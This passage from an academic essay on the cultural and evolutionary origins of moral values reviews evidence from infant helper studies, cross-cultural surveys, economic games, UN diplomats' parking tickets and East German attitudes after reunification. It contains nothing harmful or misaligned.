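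The model depends on people being willing to punish, which Heyes gives reasons to doubt. People pay to punish strangers in laboratory games, but an experimenter is always watching. In everyday life in Western countries, people seldom accept a personal loss to punish a wrong done to someone else when nobody is looking. In small-scale societies, people rarely do so unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. Punishment that involves little loss to the punisher, such as gossip or refusing to share, might work instead.

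Lozano and colleagues show that contributing can be common even when few people have internalised the norm. They added fights to their model, in which the winner takes the loser's share and rises in rank. When nothing limited how far ranks could spread, about half the population contributed, but hardly anyone had internalised the norm. Almost all the contributors were low-ranking people who had no better way to get anything. When ranks stayed closer together, internalisation became substantial.

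Kido and Takezawa gave their agents a second motive, a wish to do what most others do. An agent with only that wish stops contributing when others stop, like the villager who avoids whale meat only while the neighbours do. The norm term above instead rewards the act itself, regardless of what others do.

In all these models, the content of the norm is constant and genes set η for life. The models explain how evolution could have produced a creature that takes on new values from its group. Other evidence is needed to establish whether real societies have given their members different values.

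### Institutions and what people come to want

Some of that evidence concerns how people earn a living. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles argues that markets, firms and other economic institutions change preferences as well as incentives, by affecting how people see a situation, whether a reward displaces their other motives, and which traits parents and teachers encourage. He cites a 1959 comparison of 79 mostly non-literate societies by Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon. Societies that stored food, as farmers and herders do, tended to raise children to be obedient and responsible, while hunting and fishing societies emphasized independence more. He also cites Melvin Kohn's research in the United States, Japan and Poland, which found that people with more freedom to direct their own work valued self-direction more, including in their children.

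These findings are consistent with the idea that institutions form values, but neither proves it. A herder who trains a child to obey may be teaching what the job requires, which is a skill or a response to incentives rather than a value. Independent people may also look for jobs with little supervision, although Kohn's team tried to separate this effect from the effect of jobs on people.

Heyes describes experiments that come closer to Bowles's test, which asks whether a preference carries over outside the institution. People who had lived or played under institutions that effectively punished stinginess gave more afterwards, but they were no more likely to punish players who gave too little. Heyes infers that the institutions had trained a habit of giving, not a belief that giving is right, since people who believed that would also object to stinginess in others. Her inference is reasonable,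 but a habit of giving can include wanting to give for its own sake, as the Victorian child came to enjoy standing up. If it did here, the institutions changed a value without producing a moral conviction.

### Children who correct puppets

The dispute over how much is innate is most specific in experiments with small children. A child watches an adult do something with an object, then sees a puppet do it differently. Many three-year-olds protest, for example by calling out "No!" or "Stop!". People who believe the psychology of norms is inborn think the child is enforcing a rule. Heyes thinks the child may only find the puppet's action unfamiliar and unpleasant, and that the child has learned which words make others stop.

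The developmental psychologists Marco Schmidt, Amrisha Vaish and Hannes Rakoczy accept many of her criticisms of the innate-rules view but think her alternative credits children with too little. They favour a middle position, in which children start with a rich but not specifically moral capacity to share goals and attention with others, and use it to acquire a sense of how "we" do things. They point out that two- and three-year-olds enforce norms selectively, taking account of whether the players agreed to a rule, who owns an object and whether the offender belongs to their group. Many of the experiments also controlled for how familiar the actions were, so a mere wish to restore the familiar cannot explain the children's protests.

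In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, a reply she wrote before her article appeared in print, Heyes (2022) praises this research and grants that many of the studies had such controls. But she objects that the researchers look for results their theory predicts without asking whether a rival theory predicts them too. She wants experiments for which the theories make different predictions in advance, and her article describes one. Experimenters would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If simple learning drives the protests, the children should then object when the puppet copies the adult correctly. If they understand the adult's action as a rule, the rewards should make little difference.

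The controls for familiarity weaken the simplest part of Heyes's account but leave her appeal to past rewards largely intact, because a three-year-old has already met with approval and scolding many times over toys, turns and ownership. Her demand for a direct test between the rival explanations is therefore fair, but it applies equally to her own theory, which at this point rests mainly on showing that simple learning could explain the findings.

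### Where the predictions differ

Both versions predict differences between societies, so such differences cannot decide between them. The versions differ on how easily people learn one value compared with another. If evolution prepared children for certain values, they should learn a rule of sharing with partners faster than a rule of robbing them, given equal practice and praise. On the strong version, any such gap should vanish once researchers allow for what the children had already learned at home and for how well each rule works. Raising children on the second rule would be unethical, but Heyes suggests a milder experiment. If children copy their own group through general learning, they should quickly learn to copy outsiders, younger children or people who act carelessly when rewarded for it. If they have an inborn drive to do as their group does, such lessons should be difficult or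 impossible.

Heyes's account also predicts that societies will differ in how their members think about right and wrong, not only in which acts they condemn. Some may rely on rules for each situation, and others on guesses about what people expect. A community that stopped discussing what people ought to do might raise children with only a weak grasp of the concept of "ought". Gene–culture coevolution predicts instead that children would develop this grasp almost anywhere people live by norms.

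The two versions imply different outcomes when a society stops teaching its values. If people are predisposed to some values, a society that stops passing on its more demanding ones, such as equal concern for strangers, should drift back towards loyalty to kin and group within a generation or two. The children of chilli eaters would likewise keep their initial dislike of chilli if nobody served it to them. On the strong version, values would not drift back in any particular direction, and what replaced the old ones would depend on which new habits people found useful and praised in one another.

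## What infants and human universals show about innate moral constraints

If people are predisposed to some values, the predisposition might be visible in babies, who have been taught little, and across societies that otherwise teach very different things. Researchers have studied both to look for innate moral constraints, evolved features of the mind that affect which moral values people acquire.

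Such a constraint could be strong or weak. Evolution might have fixed some values, so that people come to hold them whatever others teach. It might only have set a limit, so that people can learn many moralities but no upbringing could instil certain values. Or it might have left a bias, so that people can learn any value but need less teaching for some than for others.

A single exception among societies is enough to disprove the claim that evolution fixed a value in everyone, or that it made a value impossible to learn. Ilongot headhunting, for example, is hard to reconcile with any innate limit on approving of the killing of innocent people. But an innate bias can exist even in a society whose values go against it, just as people are born disliking chilli even in villages where every adult enjoys it. To detect a bias, researchers have to compare how easily people learn different values,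 or how often they end up with them.

### Babies and helpful puppets

In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old babies a puppet that tried and failed to climb a steep hill. In each scene, either a Helper pushed the Climber up or a Hinderer pushed it down. The experimenters repeated the scenes until the babies lost interest, then let them choose between the Helper and the Hinderer. At both ages the babies tended to reach for the Helper. Neither character had done anything for the babies themselves, so the result seemed to show that people judge others' conduct long before anyone can explain right and wrong to them.

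Critics suspected that the babies simply liked whichever character they had seen with a bouncing Climber. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the Climber gazed towards its goal, and concluded that the babies' preference depended on the gaze.

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. In a version where a puppet struggles to open a box, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds originally chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed to repeat that result in two attempts with different experimenters. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin and showed 32 infants animated films of the hill, but only 16 reached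 for the helper.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen, Hamlin and colleagues tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who watched the Climber, 49.34 per cent preferred the Helper. Of those who instead watched characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85 per cent preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. Even if only half the included infants saw the Climber, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so a true preference much above 55 per cent is unlikely.

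The article originally suggested that attentive babies were more likely to choose the Helper or the upward pusher. Among those who had watched until their interest fell to a set level, 53.29 per cent did so, compared with 49.21 per cent of the rest. Lucca and colleagues withdrew this finding in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) because they had mistakenly reported an effect among infants who watched the lifeless object as an effect across both groups. The overall result stands, and there is now less reason to think that inattention masked a real preference.

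Babies may have no preference for helpers, in which case the 2007 result was a fluke. They may also have a weaker preference, or develop it later, or the hill scene may be a poor way to reveal it. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a review by members of the consortium, explains why it is difficult to choose between these possibilities. All 37 laboratories used the same method, so a failure of the method would produce the same result as the absence of a preference, and the COVID-19 pandemic may have affected the infants in some unknown way. Large collaborations don't always end in null results, though, and the same consortium confirmed across 67 laboratories that babies prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults use with them.

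Some newer evidence supports blaming the method for failed replications. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed babies a bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always rolled the ball back and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on screen, 22 of 24 babies looked longer at the helpful one. On average, babies looked at it for about 10 seconds and at the other for 6.6. But the effect was fragile. In the next experiment, one of the rabbits acted out of character one time in five, and only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that still find an overall preference for helpful characters after including failed replications. Such pooled estimates can be too high if laboratories that find nothing are less likely to publish.

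The hill experiment is now weak evidence on its own. The ball experiment is better evidence, but its sample was small, and looking is harder to interpret than reaching. McMillan and colleagues note that a baby may look longer at something out of surprise, interest or confusion, not just liking.

Even a reliable preference for helpful characters would show less than people often think. An eleven-month-old has spent nearly a year being fed and comforted, and may have learned that helpful characters are good to have nearby, which is the kind of general learning that Heyes emphasises. Wanting a helpful companion is also different from thinking that people ought to help. At most, the preference would suggest a bias that makes approval of helping easier to learn. A firm null result would not rule out such a bias either, since some inborn traits, such as beards, appear long after birth.

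### Approval across 60 societies

A human universal is a trait found in every known society, whatever the reason for its spread. The anthropologist Donald Brown popularised the idea in *Human Universals* (1991), and his list grew to several hundred items. The moral ones include reciprocity, generosity, empathy, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse point out in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) that Brown gave no data for these claims. The claims are therefore better treated as hypotheses than as findings.

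Curry and colleagues tested a shorter list. They hold that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, situations in which everyone can gain if people act in the right way. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to distinguish several of these problems, such as coordinating a group, stopping people from taking favours without returning them, and settling a dispute over food without a fight. From them they derive seven kinds of behaviour that they expect people everywhere to regard as good.

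They searched the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, for passages about morality in 60 societies chosen to represent the world's main regions. They found 3,460 paragraphs in 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704. Coders decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They counted words such as "virtuous" or "duty" as approval, as well as statements that failing to behave that way was shameful.

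| Behaviour | Paragraphs showing approval | Paragraphs showing disapproval | Societies with approval (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

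In 961 of 962 cases the people described approved. In the exception, one ethnographer reported that the Chuuk of the Pacific admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approve of respect for property.

The philosopher John Locke seems to have been wrong about these seven behaviours when he claimed in 1690 that for almost any moral rule, some whole society rejects it. But the survey found evidence for an average of only 4.4 of the seven values per society, and for approval of dividing disputed resources in only nine of the 60 societies, so it does not show that every society holds all seven. Some of the gaps probably reflect thin records, because societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the values.

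The coding rules also made approval easy to find. The mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Ordinary words for these behaviours often imply a judgment, so an ethnographer who calls a warrior brave rather than reckless has already partly decided whether the behaviour is good. Refraining from theft within one's own group counted as respect for property, so a people who regularly raided their neighbours could still be coded as approving of respect for property.

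The theory could also be used to explain away its exceptions. Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn a form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a larger one, and they read the Chuuk case as respect for dominance overriding respect for property. If defenders can always reply that some other kind of cooperation was at stake, the prediction becomes as hard to test as the claim that everyone wants "status".

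The seven behaviours do not cover everything that people judge morally. In a reply to the survey, Paul Bloom, one of the three psychologists behind the 2007 puppet experiment, writes that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that any community will hold a stranger to account for punching someone in the face. Curry and colleagues respond that people condemn violence when it damages cooperation and approve of it as punishment or self-defence. They accept that sexual morality still needs an explanation.

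Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies. They built a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values and had a program count them in ethnographies of the other 196 societies in the archive. Most of the values appeared in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. Alfano and colleagues considered the method validated because its results agreed well enough with the earlier hand coding. But word counts are a better guide to what an ethnographer wrote about than to what people approved of. For example, a sentence saying that villagers saw no shame in theft contains two words of condemnation, even though it reports that the villagers didn't condemn theft. The larger study is therefore good evidence that these topics come up almost everywhere, but weaker evidence that no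 society takes the opposite view of them.

### Why a value might be universal

A trait can be universal without being innate. People in every known society cook, for example, but they have to learn how. A value might be universal because human minds develop it without teaching. It might instead be a good answer to a problem every group faces, so people keep arriving at it, as Prinz suggests for rules against cheating. Or people might have learned it from common ancestors or neighbours and kept teaching it.

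These explanations lead to different expectations about unusual cases. For example, if people adopt respect for property to prevent quarrels over possessions, it should fade in a community that owns almost nothing worth quarrelling about. If its content is innate, children there should still object when someone takes something from another child's hands. If it spread by copying, its distribution should follow the history of migration and trade, and groups that split off before it spread should lack it.

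Copying also makes universals hard to count. If sixty societies inherited a rule from one ancestor, they provide only one piece of evidence, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem but acknowledge that some of it remains.

A rough calculation suggests that inheritance from common ancestors would struggle to keep a value universal without help. Suppose that all human groups once taught a certain value, and that in each generation a group has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it for good. After 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years, the share of groups that still have it is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, which is about 14 per cent. Now suppose that a group without the value has a one-in-a-hundred chance of acquiring it in each generation. The share with the value then settles at:

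chance of gain / (chance of gain + chance of loss) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91 per cent

The figures are invented, and inheritance alone would keep the value widespread if groups almost never lost it. If a group lost it only once in 100,000 generations on average, 98 per cent of groups would still have it. But the example shows that a slight tendency to regain a lost value can make it nearly universal, even if everyone could learn the alternative. That tendency could come from an evolved bias, the value's usefulness or contact with neighbours who still hold it, and researchers cannot distinguish these causes by surveying who approves of what.

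Curry and colleagues do not choose between these explanations. They describe morality as a mixture of "instincts, intuitions, inventions, and institutions", and Bloom objects that they never say which parts are innate. Comparing learning speeds, as described earlier, would help more than studying another hundred societies, especially if researchers did it where the underlying problem is rare.

### Why heritability does not settle it

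Curry and colleagues also predict that moral values will prove moderately heritable. Evidence of this kind is easy to misread. Heritability is the share of the differences among people in one population, at one time, that goes with differences in their genes:

heritability = genetic variance / (genetic variance + environmental variance)

Suppose researchers score people's concern for strangers and find a genetic variance of 4 and an environmental variance of 6, so heritability is 0.4. If schools then raise everyone's score by five points, heritability stays at 0.4 because the differences between people haven't changed. If upbringing becomes more uniform and environmental variance drops to 1, heritability doubles to 0.8, although nobody's genes have changed.

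A heritable value is therefore not necessarily fixed. Heritability also doesn't show that a value is universal, since it measures how much of the variation among people comes from genetic differences. Human genes give almost everyone two hands, but the number of hands has low heritability because most people with fewer than two lost one in an accident.

### Agreement on what is good and disagreement on what comes first

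In the earlier model of choice, a value is the weight a person gives to an outcome. The survey of 60 societies recorded only whether that weight was positive or negative. Curry and colleagues could not measure its size, but their impression was that it varied a good deal. Some societies seemed to put family before the group, and others the reverse. Some treated revenge as an overwhelming duty, while others gave it up to keep the peace.

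How much weight people give each value often decides what they do. An official might have to choose between giving a post to his cousin and giving it to a stranger who would serve the town better. If his society gives more weight to family than to the town, his neighbours will call him a good man for appointing his cousin. Where the weights are reversed, they will call the same appointment corruption. The survey would still record the same result for both societies, because both approve of helping family and of serving the town. If one society turned into the other over three centuries, its values would have changed in an important way without changing its entry in the table.

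Such disagreements also arise within a single tradition. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator on the survey, recalls that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father, though both thinkers admired family loyalty and condemned theft.

People who agree that fairness is good may still disagree about what it requires. In an experiment that the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe in their reply, one player did three times as much work as the other, and both then judged ways of splitting the earnings. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the one who had worked less thought an equal split was fairer.

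## Whether societies still disagree once beliefs and circumstances are matched

If the two players in that experiment had swapped places, they would probably have swapped opinions too. Moral disagreements between societies may arise the same way. If two peoples would judge alike given the same facts, abilities and incentives, culture has changed their beliefs and circumstances but not their values. Otherwise, they value different things, whether the difference comes from transmitted or evoked culture.

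### When the same act means different things

The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that many moral disagreements are only apparent, because the two sides are judging different acts. Medieval Christians condemned lending at interest and modern Europeans accept it. But the typical medieval borrower was a poor man who needed food, so the lender profited from his misfortune. A modern borrower is often a business that expects to make money with the loan, and interest gives the lender a share. Someone could condemn the first kind of loan and approve of the second while holding the same values.

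Solomon Asch, who developed the argument, discussed peoples who killed their ageing parents because they believed that the dead forever keep the health they had when they died. A loving child would therefore not wait until a parent was frail. Ragsdale, in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, complains that psychologists still regularly overlook how an act's meaning affects its value.

The disagreements in these examples, like those in Hume's, depend on differences in belief or circumstance. But the argument becomes empty if the "meaning" of an act includes how bad it seems, just as an appeal to a motive as broad as "status" does. To test the argument, researchers have to find out what each side thinks the act does, to whom and why, separately from how bad each side thinks it is.

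The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to do this among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children caught birds, tied strings to their legs and played with them so roughly that they often broke a wing or a leg, and the birds seldom lived long. Hopi adults rarely objected, but Brandt thought most white Americans would. He looked for a belief that could explain the difference, such as a belief that animals feel no pain or are rewarded after death, and found none. He concluded that the two groups agreed about what happened to the bird but differed in how much they cared about it, like the invented whalers who knew that whales suffered and did not care.

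Brandt's evidence is weaker than his conclusion requires. His informants found his questions perplexing and spoke of his "hard questions". The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams later objected that a visitor cannot easily tell whether people understand an act as he does. Brandt ruled out the differences in belief that he thought of, but he may have missed others that matter. He also relied on what people said and never measured what Hopi or other Americans would give up to spare a bird.

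### How to argue from disagreement

Doris and Stich (2012) discuss Brandt's case in *As a Matter of Fact*, as part of a broader argument for using evidence in ethics. In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias had set out a procedure for testing whether a moral disagreement is superficial. One lists the explanations that would make it so, such as ignorance of the facts, self-interest or faulty reasoning, and checks whether any of them accounts for the disagreement.

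Their main example is honour in the southern United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent employers a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man. The man had slept with the applicant's fiancée and taunted him about it in a bar. Southern and western employers responded more sympathetically than northern ones. When the applicant instead admitted stealing cars, the regions did not differ, so southerners were not kinder to criminals in general.

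All the employers read the same facts and had nothing to gain from the fight, and judging it took no skill. But they may have held different beliefs about what happens to a man who walks away from an insult. Nisbett and Cohen traced southern honour to herders who needed a reputation for violence because the law did little to stop thieves. A southern employer who thought such a reputation was still useful might value safety as much as a northerner does. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects this history and describes honour as a system for regulating contests over prestige. If so, the disagreement would be deeper, because honour would not be mainly a means of protecting property.

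Doris and Plakias asked whether such disagreements count against moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes an ancient version of this argument from Sextus Empiricus, who inferred from people's disagreements that nothing is good or bad by nature. Fitzpatrick, in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, defends realism by appealing to the way people ordinarily acquire norms and make moral judgments, which leaves room for careful reflection to bring them into agreement. Whether reflection would do so matters a great deal to a realist but less to the question about culture, because a southerner who would give up the code of honour after years of reflection still has a different value until then.

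### Dividing a day's wage

Economic games let researchers offer people in very different societies the same choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner. If the partner refuses, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the partner would accept any offer above zero, and the proposer, expecting this, would offer as little as possible. University students don't play this way. *Economic man in cross cultural perspective* points out that experiments with students alone cannot show whether their behavior reflects human nature or the narrow range of cultures they come from.

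Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among whale hunters in Lamalera, Indonesia. Students usually offer 40 to 50 per cent. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more and where making a living required cooperation outside the family, as whaling does. A player's wealth, age or sex did not consistently predict the offer, which suggests that people had learned a local way of dividing things.

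Henrich says the researchers put one day's wage at stake in each place, so the sums were comparable and large enough to matter. Anyone who understood the rules could make any offer, so skill can't explain why offers differed. Beliefs about the partner still might, because a proposer may offer half only because they fear the partner will refuse less.

The dictator game removes that fear because the partner has to take whatever the first player gives. *Experimenting with Social Norms* describes it as the closest thing to a pure measure of fairness. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, used it and two other games in a second round of experiments in 15 populations. They measured involvement in markets by the share of food people bought rather than produced. Where people bought more of their food, they also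 gave more in the dictator game. Followers of a world religion gave more too, though not on every measure.

Results from Fiji are also evidence against the idea that people make generous offers because they fear refusal. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich found that villagers on Yasawa Island were much less willing to punish than American students, and that most of the villagers accepted offers of zero. Proposers there had little reason to fear that a low offer would be refused, yet many still gave their partner a large share.

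Even in the games, players in different places may not be making the same choice, which is Duncker's problem again. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half. A large gift there creates a debt that the giver can call in later, so refusing may have been prudent. The Orma of Kenya recognised a related game as *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for village projects. Henrich (2004) reports that behaviour in the games varied with patterns of everyday interaction. This could mean that daily life has shaped what people value, or that players treated an unfamiliar game as the everyday situation it most resembled.

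In *Are variations in economic games really caused by culture?*, Baumard questions the cultural explanation. People everywhere might share one sense of fairness but differ over whose money it is. A player who regards the money as his own sees a small gift as generous, while one who regards it as a joint windfall sees the same gift as mean. Researchers could test this by having the first player earn the money in some places and find it in others. If the gaps between societies disappeared once everyone agreed about who owned the money, the original difference would have been in beliefs.

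Religion raises a similar difficulty. In *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, Lang, Purzycki and their colleagues (2019) had people divide coins between cups in private, using a die that nobody else could see. Those who believed in a god who watches and punishes tended to treat distant fellow believers more impartially. They may have expected the god to catch them if they cheated, in which case their impartiality came from a belief about punishment.

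The link with markets is also only a correlation. Trade may make people fairer, or communities that already dealt fairly with strangers may have found it easier to trade. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis of both games, describes earlier findings as "seemingly contradictory". The games are good evidence that legal penalties and ability do not explain the differences in how people share, but weaker evidence that people value fairness differently.

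### Children who throw sweets away

If people learn how much fairness matters, children in different societies should start out alike and become more different with age. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. An experimenter set out a portion of food for each child (sweets and snacks, according to Boston College). One child then pulled one of two handles, either to accept the division or to tip all the food away. In some rounds the deciding child would get less than the other child, and in some rounds more.

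By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were refusing deals that gave them less than another child. Children in Canada, the United States and Uganda later came to refuse deals that gave them more as well, but those in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal did not. A child who throws away four sweets because the other child would get only one is giving something up for equality. Refusing the smaller share is harder to interpret, since it could express either fairness or envy.

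The task needs no special skill and both handles work the same way everywhere, but the task doesn't fully match incentives. Children may value sweets more in one village than in another, and *Reward type influences adults’ rejections of inequality* shows that even adults respond differently in this task when the reward changes. Children may also want to look good. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) had already begun to study how the presence of another child and the experimenter's role affect these refusals.

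The age at which children start to refuse an advantage is also unsettled. McAuliffe and colleagues put it at about eight, but *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) reports such refusals in Finnish children as young as five. In *A focus on fairness* (2015), Felix Warneken, one of the researchers on the seven-society experiment, cautions that people in the other four societies might still develop the aversion as adults, when they trade more. The experiment therefore shows that children in different societies behave differently, but not that they grow up to hold different values.

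In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues reported on 326 children and 120 adults in six societies, including foragers, herders and residents of Los Angeles. Each person could take two rewards and leave a partner with none, or take one and give the partner one. Young children in all six societies shared less as they got older. From about age seven or eight, children's choices diverged between societies and moved towards those of the adults around them.

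House and colleagues later tested the role of norms directly in eight societies. Some children first heard that sharing was right, while others heard that keeping the rewards was right. Children became more responsive to these messages in middle childhood, at about the same ages in every society, and differences between societies appeared at those ages too. Adults' choices matched what other members of their society judged to be correct. This fits the view that people inherit a readiness to follow norms and learn which norms to follow from those around them. It does not show that children internalise the norm, because a child who shares right after hearing that she should may just be trying to please. Testing the same children months later, in private and among strangers who keep everything, would be more informative.

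### Accidents and intentions

People also disagree about how much a wrongdoer's intention matters. For a study published in 2016, Clark Barrett and colleagues read short stories to 322 people in ten societies. The stories described someone harming others, for example by poisoning a water supply, either deliberately or by accident. Intention made the most difference in Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village, and very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia judged poisoning the water about as bad as possible whether or not it was deliberate.

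The stories gave listeners the facts, and the listeners had nothing to gain from their verdicts, so neither ordinary factual ignorance nor incentives explain the difference well. A difference in skill or habit is more plausible. Yasawans think it improper to speculate about what goes on in other people's minds. In 2019 Rita McNamara and colleagues asked some Yasawans to think about thoughts before judging similar stories. Those participants judged failed attempts to do harm more harshly than accidents, the opposite of the usual Yasawan pattern. If a brief prompt can reverse the verdict, Yasawans probably care about intentions, and culture has affected how readily they consider them.

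### Diplomats without parking fines

Another way to match circumstances is to watch people who move. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied United Nations diplomats from 149 countries working in New York. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines, and they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in five years. The city then began removing diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets.

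The table gives unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for six countries. The corruption index is based mostly on surveys of experts and investors. A score of zero is about average, and higher scores mean more corruption.

| Country | Corruption index, 1998 | Tickets before enforcement | Tickets after enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
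| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Kuwait and Colombia show that the relationship between a country's corruption and its diplomats' parking tickets is loose. But Fisman and Miguel estimate that diplomats from a country as clean as Norway get about 80 per cent fewer tickets than those from a country as corrupt as Nigeria. National income does not explain this difference, and the pattern also holds for tickets issued late at night, well away from the UN. Enforcement had a larger effect, cutting violations by about 98 per cent, but diplomats from more corrupt countries still got proportionally more tickets afterwards.

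The study comes close to Bowles's test of whether a preference explains behaviour outside the institution that formed it. The diplomats all faced the same streets and the same lack of legal penalties, and parking legally takes no special skill. The remaining differences between countries could reflect values, but they could also reflect fear of trouble at home. Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that if fear is the explanation, the tickets would reflect a country's norms rather than the diplomat's own values. They found few newspaper stories that could have embarrassed anyone and no sign that offenders lost their posts early, so fear is a less likely explanation but still a possible one.

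Diplomats also collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, who started with very few, but this difference between countries is not statistically significant when each diplomat is compared only with himself over time. The overall rise suggests that some newcomers had obeyed the rules because they did not yet realise how safely they could break them. Others may have cared about obeying and gradually stopped caring.

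### East Germans after reunification

In 1990, after some four decades of communism, East Germans joined the West's political and economic system without moving. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a survey that asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people in need of care. In 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to give that responsibility wholly or mainly to the state. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived longest under communism.

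Answering such a question takes no skill, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln tried to remove the effect of incentives. Controlling for each household's income and chance of receiving benefits barely changed the gap between East and West Germans, while controlling for the money that poorer regions receive from the rest of Germany reduced it by about a quarter. They also considered one relevant belief, that social conditions determine a person's possibilities in life. East Germans were 11 points more likely to hold it, but this accounted for only a little of the gap.

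Other beliefs could explain more of the difference. Wanting the state to pay pensions is more like Bowles's wish for aspirin than his aversion to pain. An East German who trusts the state and distrusts private insurers may want the same thing as a West German, a secure old age. Support for state help also doesn't imply greater personal generosity. In an anonymous game that Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann ran in the 1990s, East Germans showed less solidarity with the other players than West Germans did.

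Between 1997 and 2002 the gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at this pace it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two thirds of the change came from individuals revising their views and a third from younger people replacing older ones.

The forecast was too optimistic. In 2017 East Germans still favoured the state more than West Germans did, and people who had answered all three surveys had hardly converged since 2002. Opinions about the unemployed were projected to converge by about 2025, but at the new pace the gap over care for the sick would take another 98 years to close. West Germans had also moved towards the state, so the two groups were not simply converging on the old Western view.

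Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, dispute the assumption that East and West Germans were alike before the country was divided. In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 40.6 per cent of the vote in what became East Germany and 25.4 per cent in what became West Germany. About a fifth of East Germans then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left wanted a smaller role for the state than even other West Germans did. Some of the gap that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute to communism therefore probably predates it or results from who stayed. But a fixed difference would not explain why individuals changed their views after 1990, or why the gap grew with the number of years a person had spent under communism.

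Germans born in the 1990s never lived under communism. In 2017, those with at least one East German parent were still more likely to want the state to support families and old people, but being born in the East made no clear difference in itself. The attitude therefore seems to have reached them mainly through their parents.

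## The long fall in violence and what it says about values

Records of killings go back more than seven centuries, compared with two decades for the German surveys, and they show what people did rather than what they told an interviewer. They suggest that western Europeans now kill each other far less often than their ancestors did, though their genes are nearly the same. This could mean that people no longer value the things they once killed for. They may also have become better at controlling their tempers, or more afraid of prison.

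### Counting killings since the thirteenth century

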